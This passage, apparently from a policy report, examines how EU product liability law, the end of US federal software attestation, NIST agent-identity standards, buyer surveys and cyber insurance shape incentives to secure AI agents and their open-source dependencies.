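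The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) covers more agent software than the Cyber Resilience Act does. The directive's recitals treat software as a product whether users install it or access it through the cloud. They exclude mere information, so a skill written entirely in plain language could again fall outside the law.

Open-source software that people develop or supply without a commercial purpose is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for defects in it. This keeps the threat of liability from driving volunteers to stop publishing, and places the liability on a business that can pay and can choose its components. The company can't exclude its liability to the victim by contract, or reduce it because a third party, such as an attacker, contributed to the damage. If the company breaks mandatory security rules meant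 to prevent that kind of damage, a court will presume that the product was defective unless the company shows otherwise.

However, the directive leaves out most of what supply-chain attackers take. It covers injury, damage to property that isn't used only for work, and the destruction of private data. It doesn't cover data leaks or financial losses by themselves. If malware in an agent's dependency wiped a user's family photos, the user might have a claim against the agent's maker. A company that lost its cloud keys would have no claim under the directive, although other laws or its contracts might help. In the worked example, liability had to cover about a seventh of users' losses to change the maintainer's decision, and the directive probably covers much less than that when malware steals credentials.

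Users may have to bear financial losses themselves. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that in October 2026 JPMorgan Chase warned customers that they would bear the losses if they gave an agent their login details. Separate European rules on AI liability could change this, but *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a European Parliament split over whether to revive them.

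### The US government as a buyer

US federal agencies buy enough software to influence how companies build it. Under the previous administration, agencies had to obtain a software producer's signed declaration that it followed certain secure development practices. This declaration, also called an attestation, described the company's methods and, unlike a provenance attestation, was not tied to a particular file.

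The Office of Management and Budget ended the secure software attestation requirement on 23 January 2026. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) quotes the office's complaint about "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes". Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) explains that agencies can now set their own requirements based on their needs. They can still choose to use the old form or ask for a list of a program's components.

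Steve Lipner, who heads the software industry group SAFECode, disputes that the old rule was a heavy burden, arguing in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that any organisation with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the requirements anyway. His argument is persuasive for large software companies but applies less to a small firm that would have to build such a programme first. The new policy could also raise costs for some suppliers. Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026) predicts more uncertainty, and a supplier that once completed one common form may now face different requests from different agencies.

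The AI Agent Standards Initiative at NIST, the US standards agency, supports international standards, open-source protocols and research on agent security and identity. In February 2026, NIST published a concept paper on how agents should identify themselves and receive permissions. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). In November, Galluzzo was still presenting that feedback and NIST's next steps.

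NIST's work is not binding, but the law firm Pillsbury notes that NIST's frameworks often influence regulators and the terms on which organisations buy software. A common standard from NIST would make agent identity cheaper to adopt, but the prospect of one also gives companies an excuse to postpone work on it.

### Private buyers and insurers

A large customer can demand a control without waiting for a law or a standard. In January 2026, 150 IT and security decision-makers were asked how security controls for agents would affect their renewal of important software contracts. Okta's *Survey* (2026) reports that 17% called the controls a significant requirement, 59% expected them to have a strong positive influence and 22% expected a moderate one.

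Okta sells identity software and commissioned the survey. Its article also describes the same 17% and 59% as opinions about Cross App Access, a protocol that Okta promotes, so it is unclear what respondents had in mind. Only the 17% suggests a condition that might lose a supplier the contract, and those respondents were describing their intentions rather than clauses they had signed. Contract terms don't bind the author of a free package unless the supplier passes the requirement on and pays for the work.

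Insurance could reward controls more gradually. Insurers pay for their customers' losses, so they have a reason to charge less if a customer confines its agents and replaces credentials regularly. Many cyber insurers already ask applicants whether they use multi-factor authentication. Applicants would find a question about agents harder to answer reliably, since a company may not know which agents its developers run or whether the agents' sandboxes are on.

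In light of the new European liability rules, Reed Smith advises companies to check whether their insurance covers claims over software and lost data, and to look closely at exclusions. An insurer that can't estimate the risk from agents may exclude it, which leaves the loss with the company and gives it a strong reason to adopt controls. An insurer that covers the risk without asking about controls weakens that reason. Insurance mainly affects the company that runs the agent, so it encourages sandboxes and short-lived credentials much more than signing by volunteers who maintain the agent's dependencies.
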